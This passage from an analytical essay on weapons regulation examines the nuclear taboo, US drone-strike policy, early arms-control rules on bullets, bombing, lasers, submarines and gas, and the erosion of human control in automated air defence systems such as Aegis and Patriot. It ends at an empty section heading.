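The main objection is that deterrence explains the same record without a taboo. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and from then on an American nuclear strike risked a Soviet reply, even in a war against a Soviet ally. There were also practical reasons for restraint, since Korea and Vietnam offered few targets that suited the bomb, and in the early 1950s the Air Force wanted to save its stockpile for a war in Europe.

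Deterrence fits the years before 1949 less well, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly. During the Berlin blockade, Truman would not let his generals hold the weapons. He told them "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But he gave up little by this restraint in 1948, when the head of Strategic Air Command said it could take five days to get a single bomber into the air.

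Public feeling against nuclear weapons is also less stable than Tannenwald's account requires. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, predicted that voters might force a reluctant president to use the bomb to save American lives. In a 2013 survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional strikes on a terrorist laboratory. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Most people apparently dislike nuclear weapons but will accept their use when they are more effective.

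Deterrence is probably enough to explain why the superpowers did not attack each other, but not why Eisenhower thought there was a taboo on nuclear weapons that he had to destroy. He had the weapons, a doctrine for using them and little personal objection. The taboo seems to have been real among officials from the 1950s onward, though nobody can say whether it would have held in a war the United States was losing.

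### Armed drones

The United States first used the armed Predator drone in combat on 7 October 2001, the first night of its campaign in Afghanistan. On 3 November 2002 the CIA used one in Yemen to kill Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, an al-Qaeda leader, and five other men in his car. Yemen was not a battlefield in any ordinary sense, so the strike was a new practice that later rules had to address. Sixteen months before the strike, the American ambassador to Israel had publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings as extrajudicial.

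Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, argue that access to drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. These states stretched legal terms such as "imminence", which limits when a country may strike first in self-defence. Their broader readings left the law less clear, which makes it easier for a government to justify the next strike. The timing is consistent with this argument, but the attacks of September 2001 might have changed American views even without drones. The United States had already fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in 1998, before it had armed drones.

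Barack Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance on 22 May 2013, ten and a half years after the Yemen strike. It covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", so it did not apply to Afghanistan. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and there had to be near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants.

If the guidance restrained the practice, strikes and civilian deaths should have fallen after it was issued. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, kept the most detailed count of both in Pakistan, where the CIA carried out most of its strikes.

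| Year | Strikes in Pakistan | Civilians killed (low and high estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 128 | 89–197 |
| 2011 | 75 | 52–152 |
| 2012 | 50 | 13–63 |
| 2013 | 27 | 0–4 |
| 2014 | 25 | 0–2 |

Most of the fall in Pakistan came before the guidance. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Obama had secretly exempted Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement, so that requirement cannot have caused the fall. In Yemen, where the guidance did apply, a strike hit a wedding convoy in December 2013 and killed about a dozen people. Human Rights Watch concluded that some, and possibly all, of them were civilians.

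The casualty figures are rough. For 2009 to 2015, the US government admitted to between 64 and 116 civilian deaths outside war zones, while the bureau estimated between 380 and 801. The downward trend in Pakistan is much more reliable than any single number in the table.

There is a better argument for restraint. Officials had been drafting the standards since at least 2012, so the practice may have tightened because they knew what was coming. The later revisions give some idea of how much the text mattered:

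- In October 2017 Donald Trump replaced the guidance. Targets no longer had to pose an imminent threat to Americans, and commanders could approve more strikes without the White House. Africa Command reported 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, up from about 15 in 2016.
- In October 2022 Joe Biden brought back presidential approval for most targets and tightened the protection of civilians.
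- In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had loosened the limits again. American strikes in Somalia passed a hundred that year, compared with about fifty in Biden's whole term.

Strikes rose and fell with the rules, but presidents tended to change the rules before signing a formal policy. Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from the Obama standards early in 2017, months before he signed his own policy. Biden required White House approval for strikes from his first day in office, 21 months before he signed his. After Biden's interim order, the United States carried out no strikes in Somalia for six months. This is decent evidence that an order can restrain a force, although Trump had just withdrawn most of the American troops that such strikes protected. In each case the president's preference seems to have driven both the strikes and the later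 policy.

### Where the two cases fall

Under the four-outcome test, each practice needs its own date and its own answer.

| Practice | First use | Written rule | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders drop atomic bombs as they become ready | 6 August 1945 | Marshall's note, 10 August 1945 | 4 days | Use first and then restrained |
| Targeted killing by drone away from battlefields | 3 November 2002 | Presidential Policy Guidance, 22 May 2013 | 10 years 6 months | Mostly use first and then codified |

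NSC-30 has no row in the table because it did not change what anyone was doing. The nuclear case counts as restraint because of a handwritten note, a president's revulsion, and whatever mixture of fear and taboo kept his successors from using nuclear weapons. The locks on nuclear weapons also restrained an existing practice, but that practice was alert duty, not use in battle, so they fall outside the test. The plans and advance authorisations of the 1950s also fall outside it, because they were permissive rules for a war that did not happen.

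The drone entry is qualified with "mostly" because the guidance may have spared some civilians in Yemen and Somalia, where the casualty counts are too poor to tell. But every version since 2013 has rested on the assumption that the United States may kill suspected terrorists by drone in countries where it is not openly at war, and eleven years of strikes had settled that larger question before anyone signed a policy.

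## When rules came first, did they hold?

About half of the rules that came first held up. States agreed to ban or limit explosive bullets, bombs dropped from balloons, gas shells and blinding lasers before armies had used them much. Between the world wars, they also made rules for submarines and poison gas, both of which had been used in the first war.

Neil Renic, who studies the law and ethics of war, told a seminar at the University of Oxford that rules can come before a weapon is used in battle, during its early use, or after long and wide use. A 2025 article from the same research project examines early rules on explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers. Renic and his colleagues argue that acting early changes both the military and the moral argument. Governments have to guess how useful the weapon will be when they negotiate, and campaigners have no victims to point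 to. When the Hague peace conference of 1899 discussed gas shells, the American delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had developed them yet, so nobody could prove they were cruel. Campaigners try to get round this lack of evidence by comparing the new weapon with one the public already hates.

Renic and his colleagues call a rule early if it came before the weapon was used extensively, not necessarily before its first use. Union troops had fired some explosive bullets in the American Civil War, and Austria had sent bombs over Venice by balloon in 1849. The definition is sensible here because no army had come to rely on either weapon.

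### Explosive bullets

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 there was a version that also exploded on soft targets, which in practice meant people, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an introduction to the treaty on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

The Russian government was willing to give up the bullet if others did, and may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting it. In 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg, where nineteen states, most of those then in existence, renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The smallest artillery shell of the time weighed about that much, so the ban did not affect artillery. The preamble, in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*,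 describes a limit at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity".

Britain wanted to keep its technical advantages for wars in its empire, so it obtained a clause restricting the promise to wars among the parties. Nearly all the parties were European, so British troops could still lawfully fire explosive bullets at most of the people they were likely to fight in the empire. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation among European armies, quotes the clause in full.

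France and Prussia, both parties to the ban, went to war in 1870. Each accused the other of firing explosive bullets, with little proof, and the bullets never became standard infantry ammunition. In the First World War, pilots fired exploding bullets at airships and aircraft, and states came to accept this. The ban therefore held for the use that had worried the delegates in 1868, but not for use against aircraft and airships, where ordinary bullets worked badly.

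The 1868 declaration also affected a weapon that its delegates had not foreseen. In the 1890s British troops complained that the small bullets of their new rifle often failed to stop an attacker, and a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded inside the body. Ministers told Parliament that these were legal because they did not explode, but found it harder to answer the charge that they broke the spirit of the declaration. The 1899 conference banned expanding bullets over British objections, and by 1907 Britain had accepted the ban. Renic and his colleagues think that an early rule makes similar weapons more likely to be regulated, and this is their best example. However, some delegations also seem to have been pleased to deprive Britain of a useful bullet.

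### Bombing from the air

The same conference agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Nobody could aim a bomb accurately from a balloon, but the delegates set a time limit because they expected a steerable and more accurate airship before long. Britain refused to ratify the ban. Lord Wolseley, one of its senior soldiers, had urged the armed forces to explore balloon bombing as a way for a small army to make up for its size.

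By 1907 the governments had changed sides. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewing the ban, while Britain feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy and wanted it extended. A government's view of an early ban can evidently depend on who it expects to have the better weapon. The ban was not generally renewed, and states instead added "by whatever means" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns. That protected few large cities, since most had troops or guns somewhere.

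An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman positions in Libya in November 1911. By 1918 all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923 and included an article against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no state adopted the rules. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether, and other governments objected that airliners could also drop bombs. Governments publicly promised to spare civilians when the Second World War began. In May 1940, the day after German bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam, the British cabinet allowed attacks on industrial Germany east of the Rhine. From February 1942 British crews had orders to aim at the morale of the civilian population. States did not agree on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

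Renic and his colleagues accept that the early air rules failed for most of the century, but argue they still had value. In 1915 the French felt obliged to justify bombing German factories by pointing out that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the same rules as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

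These examples show that governments knew they needed an excuse, but that is weak evidence that the rules restrained them. The 1977 rules came 78 years after the balloon ban, and governments that remembered the burned cities would probably have adopted something similar anyway. Almost any failed rule seems to count as valuable if it only has to be built on decades later.

### Blinding lasers

Armies of the late twentieth century used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a laser might also blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986 at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Most governments thought the weapon was science fiction. The ICRC brought experts together and in 1994 published a pamphlet that compared laser victims with soldiers blinded by gas in 1918. Human Rights Watch and groups working for blind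 people joined the campaign.

Two laser weapons that could blind people went on sale early in 1995, which ended some of the indifference. The Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its research programme shortly before the next negotiations. In October 1995, states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the UN convention under which they now discuss autonomous weapons.

The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It does not cover a range-finder that happens to blind somebody, an exception the United States had wanted. Armies therefore kept lasers for other uses when they gave up those designed to blind.

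No army is confirmed to have used purpose-built blinding lasers on any scale since then. The ICRC (2026) cites the protocol and the 1868 declaration as precedents for limits on autonomous weapons. The sequence also fits Renic's argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best time to make a rule is when people expect a battle-ready version of the weapon soon. By then the danger is believable, and no army has yet organised itself around the weapon.

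Governments already doubted that blinding lasers would be much use in battle, so the weapon might have disappeared without a treaty. The cancelled American programme is decent evidence that the campaign had some effect. But no army has since fought a war in which it badly needed such a laser, so it is too early to say whether the rule would hold under pressure.

### Submarines

Unlike the earlier rules, the submarine rules came after submarines had been widely used. German submarines had sunk merchant ships without warning in the First World War. Britain and the United States insisted that submarines follow the old procedure for surface warships, which meant stopping and searching a merchant ship and getting the people aboard to safety before sinking it.

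Governments spent much of the 1920s and 1930s trying to put this rule into a treaty. A 1922 draft would have let courts punish offenders as if for piracy, but France refused to ratify it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept the procedure and dropped the criminal penalty, as Dönitz's lawyer later pointed out in a speech held by the Nuremberg Trials Project. In 1936 the parties extended the rule indefinitely. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety under the rule only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The rule is still in force and has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*.

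The rule was clear but nearly unworkable for submarines. A submarine has no spare sailors to take over a captured ship and no room for survivors. To stop and search a ship, it has to surface, where even a merchant ship's gun can sink it.

Germany accepted the rule anyway. The naval minister told the British Parliament that Germany would keep to it whether or not other powers did (Hansard, 1935). The German navy put the rule into the code it issued to submarine commanders. Admiral Karl Dönitz maintained in testimony that he had trained his crews to attack merchant shipping within those limits (Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*).

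This lasted about six weeks. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* (Mallison and Mallison) describes how each side's preparations undermined the rule. Britain's 1938 handbook told merchant captains they could fire first on a submarine if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and later instructions announced that it had. By 17 October 1939, German submarines had orders to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

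The American reversal is harder to blame on Japan's conduct at sea. In 1922 the US delegation stated on the record that any administration attempting unlimited submarine warfare would fall. On 7 December 1941 the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Morgan (2016), reviewing Joel Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*, times the order at 5:52 p.m. in Washington, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

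The Navy had prepared for unrestricted warfare. Wisecup (2010), in another review of Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*, recounts that Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended it in a memo of March 1941. The General Board, a panel of senior officers, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the report. He knew the State Department would never agree, so he decided not to raise the matter before the war began, but he made his intentions clear to the admiral commanding in the Philippines, partly through an officer who carried the message in person. Holwitt found no document showing that civilian leaders took part in the decision.

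The treaty does not seem to have delayed the wartime order at all, but it had shaped eleven years of American peacetime training. Many submarine captains believed that other navies would hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. They learned to be cautious and practised against fast warships, so they had to work out most of their tactics against merchant shipping after the war started.

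The Nuremberg tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had broken the 1936 protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared war zones. According to Harbin's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, it also faulted him for his orders not to rescue survivors. The tribunal did not base his ten-year sentence on these breaches, partly because of written evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz stated that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors when this added undue danger or stopped them from carrying out their mission.

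Mallison and Mallison think even the finding on neutral ships was wrong, because nearly all of those in the Atlantic zones were working for the Allied war effort. They also describe the worst case of a rescue going wrong. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship *Laconia*, found 1,800 Italian prisoners aboard, and broadcast an offer of immunity to any ship that came to help. Dönitz sent more submarines. An American bomber attacked the original submarine while it was towing lifeboats, and the next day Dönitz forbade all such rescues.

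The US Navy's legal handbook still contains the 1936 rule. But Harbin lists exceptions to it, including one for when the enemy has integrated its merchant ships into its war effort and following the rule would endanger the submarine or prevent its mission. That exception would cover most of a major war at sea. The treaty's text has survived, but its meaning in the handbook has changed to fit what navies did.

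### Poison gas

In 1899 the Hague conference banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Chemists could already make the gases, but no army had a working gas shell. The wording left two loopholes. A shell that contained both shrapnel and an irritant had more than one object, and German guns fired some of these in 1914. The ban also covered only projectiles, and on 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry it into the French lines. German officials argued that cylinders were not projectiles, but this was a weak legal argument because a separate Hague rule banned poison of any kind. Britain released its own gas that September, and by the usual estimates gas killed about 90,000 soldiers before the war ended.

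The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and anything similar, in war. Many states ratified it on condition that they could reply in kind, so in effect it was a promise not to use gas first. It had no inspectors and no penalties.

In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) offers a reason why this wording has lasted. He distinguishes vague rules, whose limits are unclear enough for each government to read them in its own favour, from general rules, which name a broad category that plainly includes new inventions. He had 450 national security lawyers write advice about an imaginary technology, and varied the treaty's wording, the technology's novelty and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. General wording made the lawyers more inclined to think the treaty applied, even when the technology was new and the client wanted to use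 it.

The gas treaties fit this pattern. The 1925 protocol has about 350 words and covered several later inventions without amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages, and its parties had to amend it to cover novichok, a group of nerve agents, with the agreement of the state that had invented them. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons is, in Canfil's terms, vague rather than general. But his experiment measured how lawyers interpret a rule, not whether soldiers obey it, so it does little to explain what happened to the submarine rule, whose meaning hardly anyone doubted.

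In the Second World War the main powers in Europe did not use gas on each other in battle, although all of them had it. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps on an enormous scale, so an aversion to killing with gas does not explain its restraint in battle. It had made roughly 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent for which the Allies had no equivalent.

Elsewhere the protocol did not prevent gas attacks on countries that could not retaliate with gas. Italy, a party to the protocol, sprayed Ethiopian troops and villages with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

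### Legro's comparison

Submarines, bombers and gas all caused outrage in the First World War, and governments discussed limits on all three before the Second. Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, compared how these limits fared in his book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*. The strength of a rule was a poor predictor of whether it held. The submarine rule was precise, and the major naval powers had accepted it, yet it collapsed almost as completely as the air rules, which no government had adopted.

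Legro's explanation is each service's culture, meaning its beliefs about the proper way to fight. Those beliefs affect what officers train for and what they recommend to political leaders when a war is going badly.

- The German submarine force expected to win by sinking merchant ships, and pressed for permission to do so. The Royal Navy thought of submarines as helpers for its battleships and was slower to remove its own limits.
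- The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. The German air force gave more attention to supporting armies, and Britain was in some respects the first of the two to move towards a strategic bombing campaign.
- Neither the British nor the German army had much liking for gas, which slowed down an advance and suited trenches that both hoped to avoid. They prepared for it poorly and did not ask to use it.

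If Legro is right, a rule survives when it forbids something a military service did not much want to do, because officers then have little reason to look for a way around it.

American submarines are a problem for this account. Their captains had trained to fight warships, so by Legro's reasoning the Navy should have hesitated to attack merchant ships, and it did not. Military usefulness better explains the order to attack them. Submarines were the only American naval weapon that could reach across the Pacific in 1941, and Japan depended on imports. Legro could reply that some officers had long planned attacks on Japanese trade, but then the Navy had two cultures, and he would need to explain why that one won.

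Usefulness explains the case of bombing less well. In 1941 a British study of photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have hit their target had dropped bombs within five miles of it. The air force carried on and asked for more bombers, partly because Britain had few other ways of attacking Germany at the time, but the officers' faith in bombing clearly went beyond the evidence.

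Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for the restraint with gas. It also explains why gas was used in Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate in kind. In 1944 Winston Churchill demanded a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. His military chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. One of Hitler's chemical experts had told him that the Allies could probably also make Germany's nerve agent, tabun. This was wrong, but it may have helped to deter him.

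Still, Britain and Germany could also retaliate against each other's cities, and that did not prevent the bombing. Fear of retaliation also does not explain why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific in 1945. Japan could do little in return, the United States had not ratified the protocol, and some American officers wanted to use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels.

Legro's theory helps here, because services that dislike a weapon prepare badly for it and then have more to fear from an enemy who might be ready. The treaty text probably helped too. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the 1899 ban, although armies broke it, had marked gas as a separate category of weapon, so using it always required a special decision. Bombers were not set apart in this way, since the same aircraft could attack a bridge one night and a city the next. All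 three explanations fit the British decision of 1944, and it seems unlikely that anyone will establish how much each contributed.

### What the rules that held had in common

| Rule | Wide use before the rule? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | No | Mostly held |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | No | Lapsed, and bombing of cities followed |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No | Collapsed by 1915 |
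| Gas, 1925 | Yes | Held in battle between the main powers in Europe, failed in Ethiopia and China |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | Collapsed in weeks |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Has held without a hard test |

Timing does not sort these cases. Two of the four early rules held, and so did one of the two later ones. These are the conditions that seem to matter more:

- Forces could manage without the weapon. Explosive bullets and blinding lasers support this, and bombers and submarines support the reverse. Four cases out of six is the best score of any condition, with the gas rules hard to place because opinions of gas changed so much between 1915 and 1939.
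- The service concerned did not want the weapon. Legro's evidence covers three weapons in one war, and the American submarine campaign counts against him.
- The enemy could reply in kind. Only the 1925 gas rule clearly supports this, and the bombing of cities contradicts it.
- The wording left no cheap way round. The evidence is a single comparison, between the gas rules of 1899 and 1925.
- Units could obey without putting themselves in much more danger. This rests on the submarine rule alone.

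Six rules are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially as the conditions overlap. For example, a service that sees no use for a weapon will seldom want it. Usefulness can also change quickly. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague lost almost nothing by giving up bombing from balloons, but eight years later several of the same governments refused to renew the promise.

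## How did automated air defence change human control?

The treaties on gas, submarines and bombing limited which targets armed forces could attack and which weapons they could use. None addressed how much of the decision to attack a machine could take over, because machines took over very little of it until the Cold War. Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War had sights that corrected for the target's movement, but they still tracked the aircraft by hand and fired the guns themselves.

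Faster aircraft and guided missiles left less time for human decisions. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet missiles that flew low over the water, and naval planners worried that their defences reacted too slowly. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), such worries led to a wave of automatic short-range guns and missiles that entered service between 1978 and 1980.

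### Three systems and what they leave to the crew

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot work in much the same way. A radar detects and tracks an object. A computer compares the object's speed, height and course with stored profiles to work out what it probably is, and ranks the threats if there are several. Aegis and Patriot also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Then either a person or the system itself fires.

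Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a single ship at close range. In manual mode, an operator authorises each firing. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire on anything that fits its settings, and the operator can only stop it. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, so the operator has little time to decide.

Aegis connects the radars, computers and weapons of a cruiser or destroyer, and can track more than a hundred targets at once. Paul Scharre, who helped to draft the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy, describes the four Aegis modes in *Army of None* (2018). In three of them, a person must act before the ship launches a missile, although the computer may do most of the preparation. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered beforehand, unless someone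 stops it. The Navy calls these conditions "doctrine statements", although they are settings that the crew can change at sea rather than doctrine in the usual sense.

The US Army bought Patriot, a mobile missile battery, to shoot down aircraft. The manufacturer, Raytheon, added a defence against ballistic missiles shortly before the 1991 Gulf War. In semi-automatic mode, the operators make every decision to fire. In automatic mode, once the operators have set the battery to "ready", it can fire without further action from them, and they have a few seconds to veto the shot.

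| System | Entered US service | Years before the 2012 directive | Crew's part in the most automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 1980 | 32 | Watch and, if necessary, stop the gun |
| Aegis | 1983 | 29 | Enter conditions in advance, stop a firing |
| Patriot | Mid-1980s | About 27 | Set the battery to "ready", veto a shot |

The directive in the table is the first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, which was the first national policy on weapon autonomy. The delay is shorter if counted from first use in war, but the weapons still came before the directive. Patriot batteries fired in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. In the same war, an American frigate's Phalanx in automatic mode fired at a cloud of decoy material and hit the battleship *Missouri*.

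An American law of 1987 requires human control over certain missile defences, but it probably never applied to Patriot. It requires an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before those defences use lethal force. Bode and Watts apply the law to Patriot and point out that nobody has ever defined the phrase. But Congress was thinking of Ronald Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles, and the law covers defences that strike missiles early in flight, while Patriot strikes them near the end.

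In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that the law has made little difference to how armed forces develop and operate air defences. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with these systems for more than 35 years. In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, he writes that a force can meet a requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

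### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

Captain Will Rogers himself gave the order to launch missiles at the Iran Air flight. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and forty seconds, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and another gun that would not fire.

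The investigation reconstructed the mistake from the ship's data tapes:

- The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his screen as it took off. The device that read IFF replies did not follow the selected aircraft, and for almost ninety seconds it went on listening near the airfield. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground there, and he announced an F-14.
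- Another sailor reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing the whole time.
- The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Officers had to read it as a number on a small display at their own consoles. The captain's air-defence adviser had one directly in front of him and did not check it.

Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure an attack is coming unconsciously distorts information that does not fit. The crew had some reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned that Iran might attack over the holiday weekend, and American ships in the area had issued 150 warnings to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

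The computer's altitude data had been correct. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last of them may have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have resolved the question in the time available. But the frigate USS *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, received the same data over a radio link, and its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

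The Navy changed its equipment and training more than its rules on when to fire. Washington had loosened those rules after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, killing 37 sailors, and commanders knew they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules, but he did recommend showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF reader follow the selected aircraft, and flying some target drones like airliners in exercises. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and said nobody would be disciplined. Bode and Watts add that a seven-year research project led to a series of changes in the Aegis displays.

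### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted incorrect computer classifications. On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

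The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had poor information about what else was in the air. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have, and was broad enough to include a descending jet.

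The crew were fully trained, but their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry also listed among the causes.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, the commander had only meant to get the launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. Unlike the Tornado shootdown, which followed a bad decision by the Patriot crew, this one seems to have happened without anyone deciding to fire.

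The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot had done well against missiles. It fired at all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But the panel also found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, whereas there were only nine enemy missiles in thirty days, alongside about 41,000 allied flights.

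Even a very reliable computer will cause trouble at that ratio. Operators see the same symbol on the screen whether an alarm is real or false. Suppose the computer mistakes one flight in ten thousand for a missile. Over the month it raises about four false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that always trusts it will fire at about four friendly aircraft. If it mistakes one flight in a thousand, it raises 41 false alarms, and more than four in five of all its alarms are wrong.

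The Army had made that trust more dangerous. According to Bode and Watts, it became so confident in Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 that it lowered the experience and training levels of its crews. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The Army's confidence rested partly on official claims that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Iraqi missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation put Patriot's success rate below 9 per cent.

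The board wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. Instead, a new rule of engagement required a battery to get specific permission from the Air Force controller before firing. Hawley judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives before the controller can give permission. Training became slightly longer but otherwise changed little. The rule restraining Patriot's automatic mode therefore came twelve years after the mode was first used in war. Nine missiles in a month is a light attack, though, and an army facing dozens in one night would have good reason to drop the requirement.

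Both accidents stemmed partly from design choices that officials and engineers had made years earlier, such as leaving altitude off the large screens. Ding (2024) compares four cases in which software contributed to military accidents, including these two, and argues that the choices of senior procurement officials and contractors were central in all of them.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

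Bode and Watts wanted to know whether the problems with Aegis and Patriot were typical. They catalogued 28 air defence systems from the 1970s onward, which at least sixty countries have operated, and recorded how upgrades had changed each one. They also studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft: Aegis, Patriot, the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor-M1 that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

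Two measurements served as proxies for the loss of human control: how long a system in automatic mode took to fire at a target after detecting it, and how many targets it could handle simultaneously. Many of the short-range systems react in about six seconds. Russia's S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once.

Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from controlling automated air defence weapons to supervising them. This happened through a series of fairly small software updates, and no government announced a decision to reduce the operators' role. Supervision is also harder than it sounds, because an operator who has watched the computer work correctly for hours has to notice the one time it is wrong, work out why, and intervene within seconds. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have come to accept this as normal,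 which is the process that Bode and Huelss had described in theory.

The evidence for this is uneven. The study relies on manufacturers' marketing, government factsheets, press reports and other researchers' databases. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret, so a system may have an automatic mode that crews don't use much. Both of their measurements are of the machines. It is reasonable to infer from the machines' speed that people have less to do, but only the Patriot case documents the change in any detail. Bode and Watts also think that the crew in the Tor-M1 accident were probably in manual mode. Manual mode would not have helped that crew much, because they had lost contact with their superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw.

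### Is missile defence a special case?

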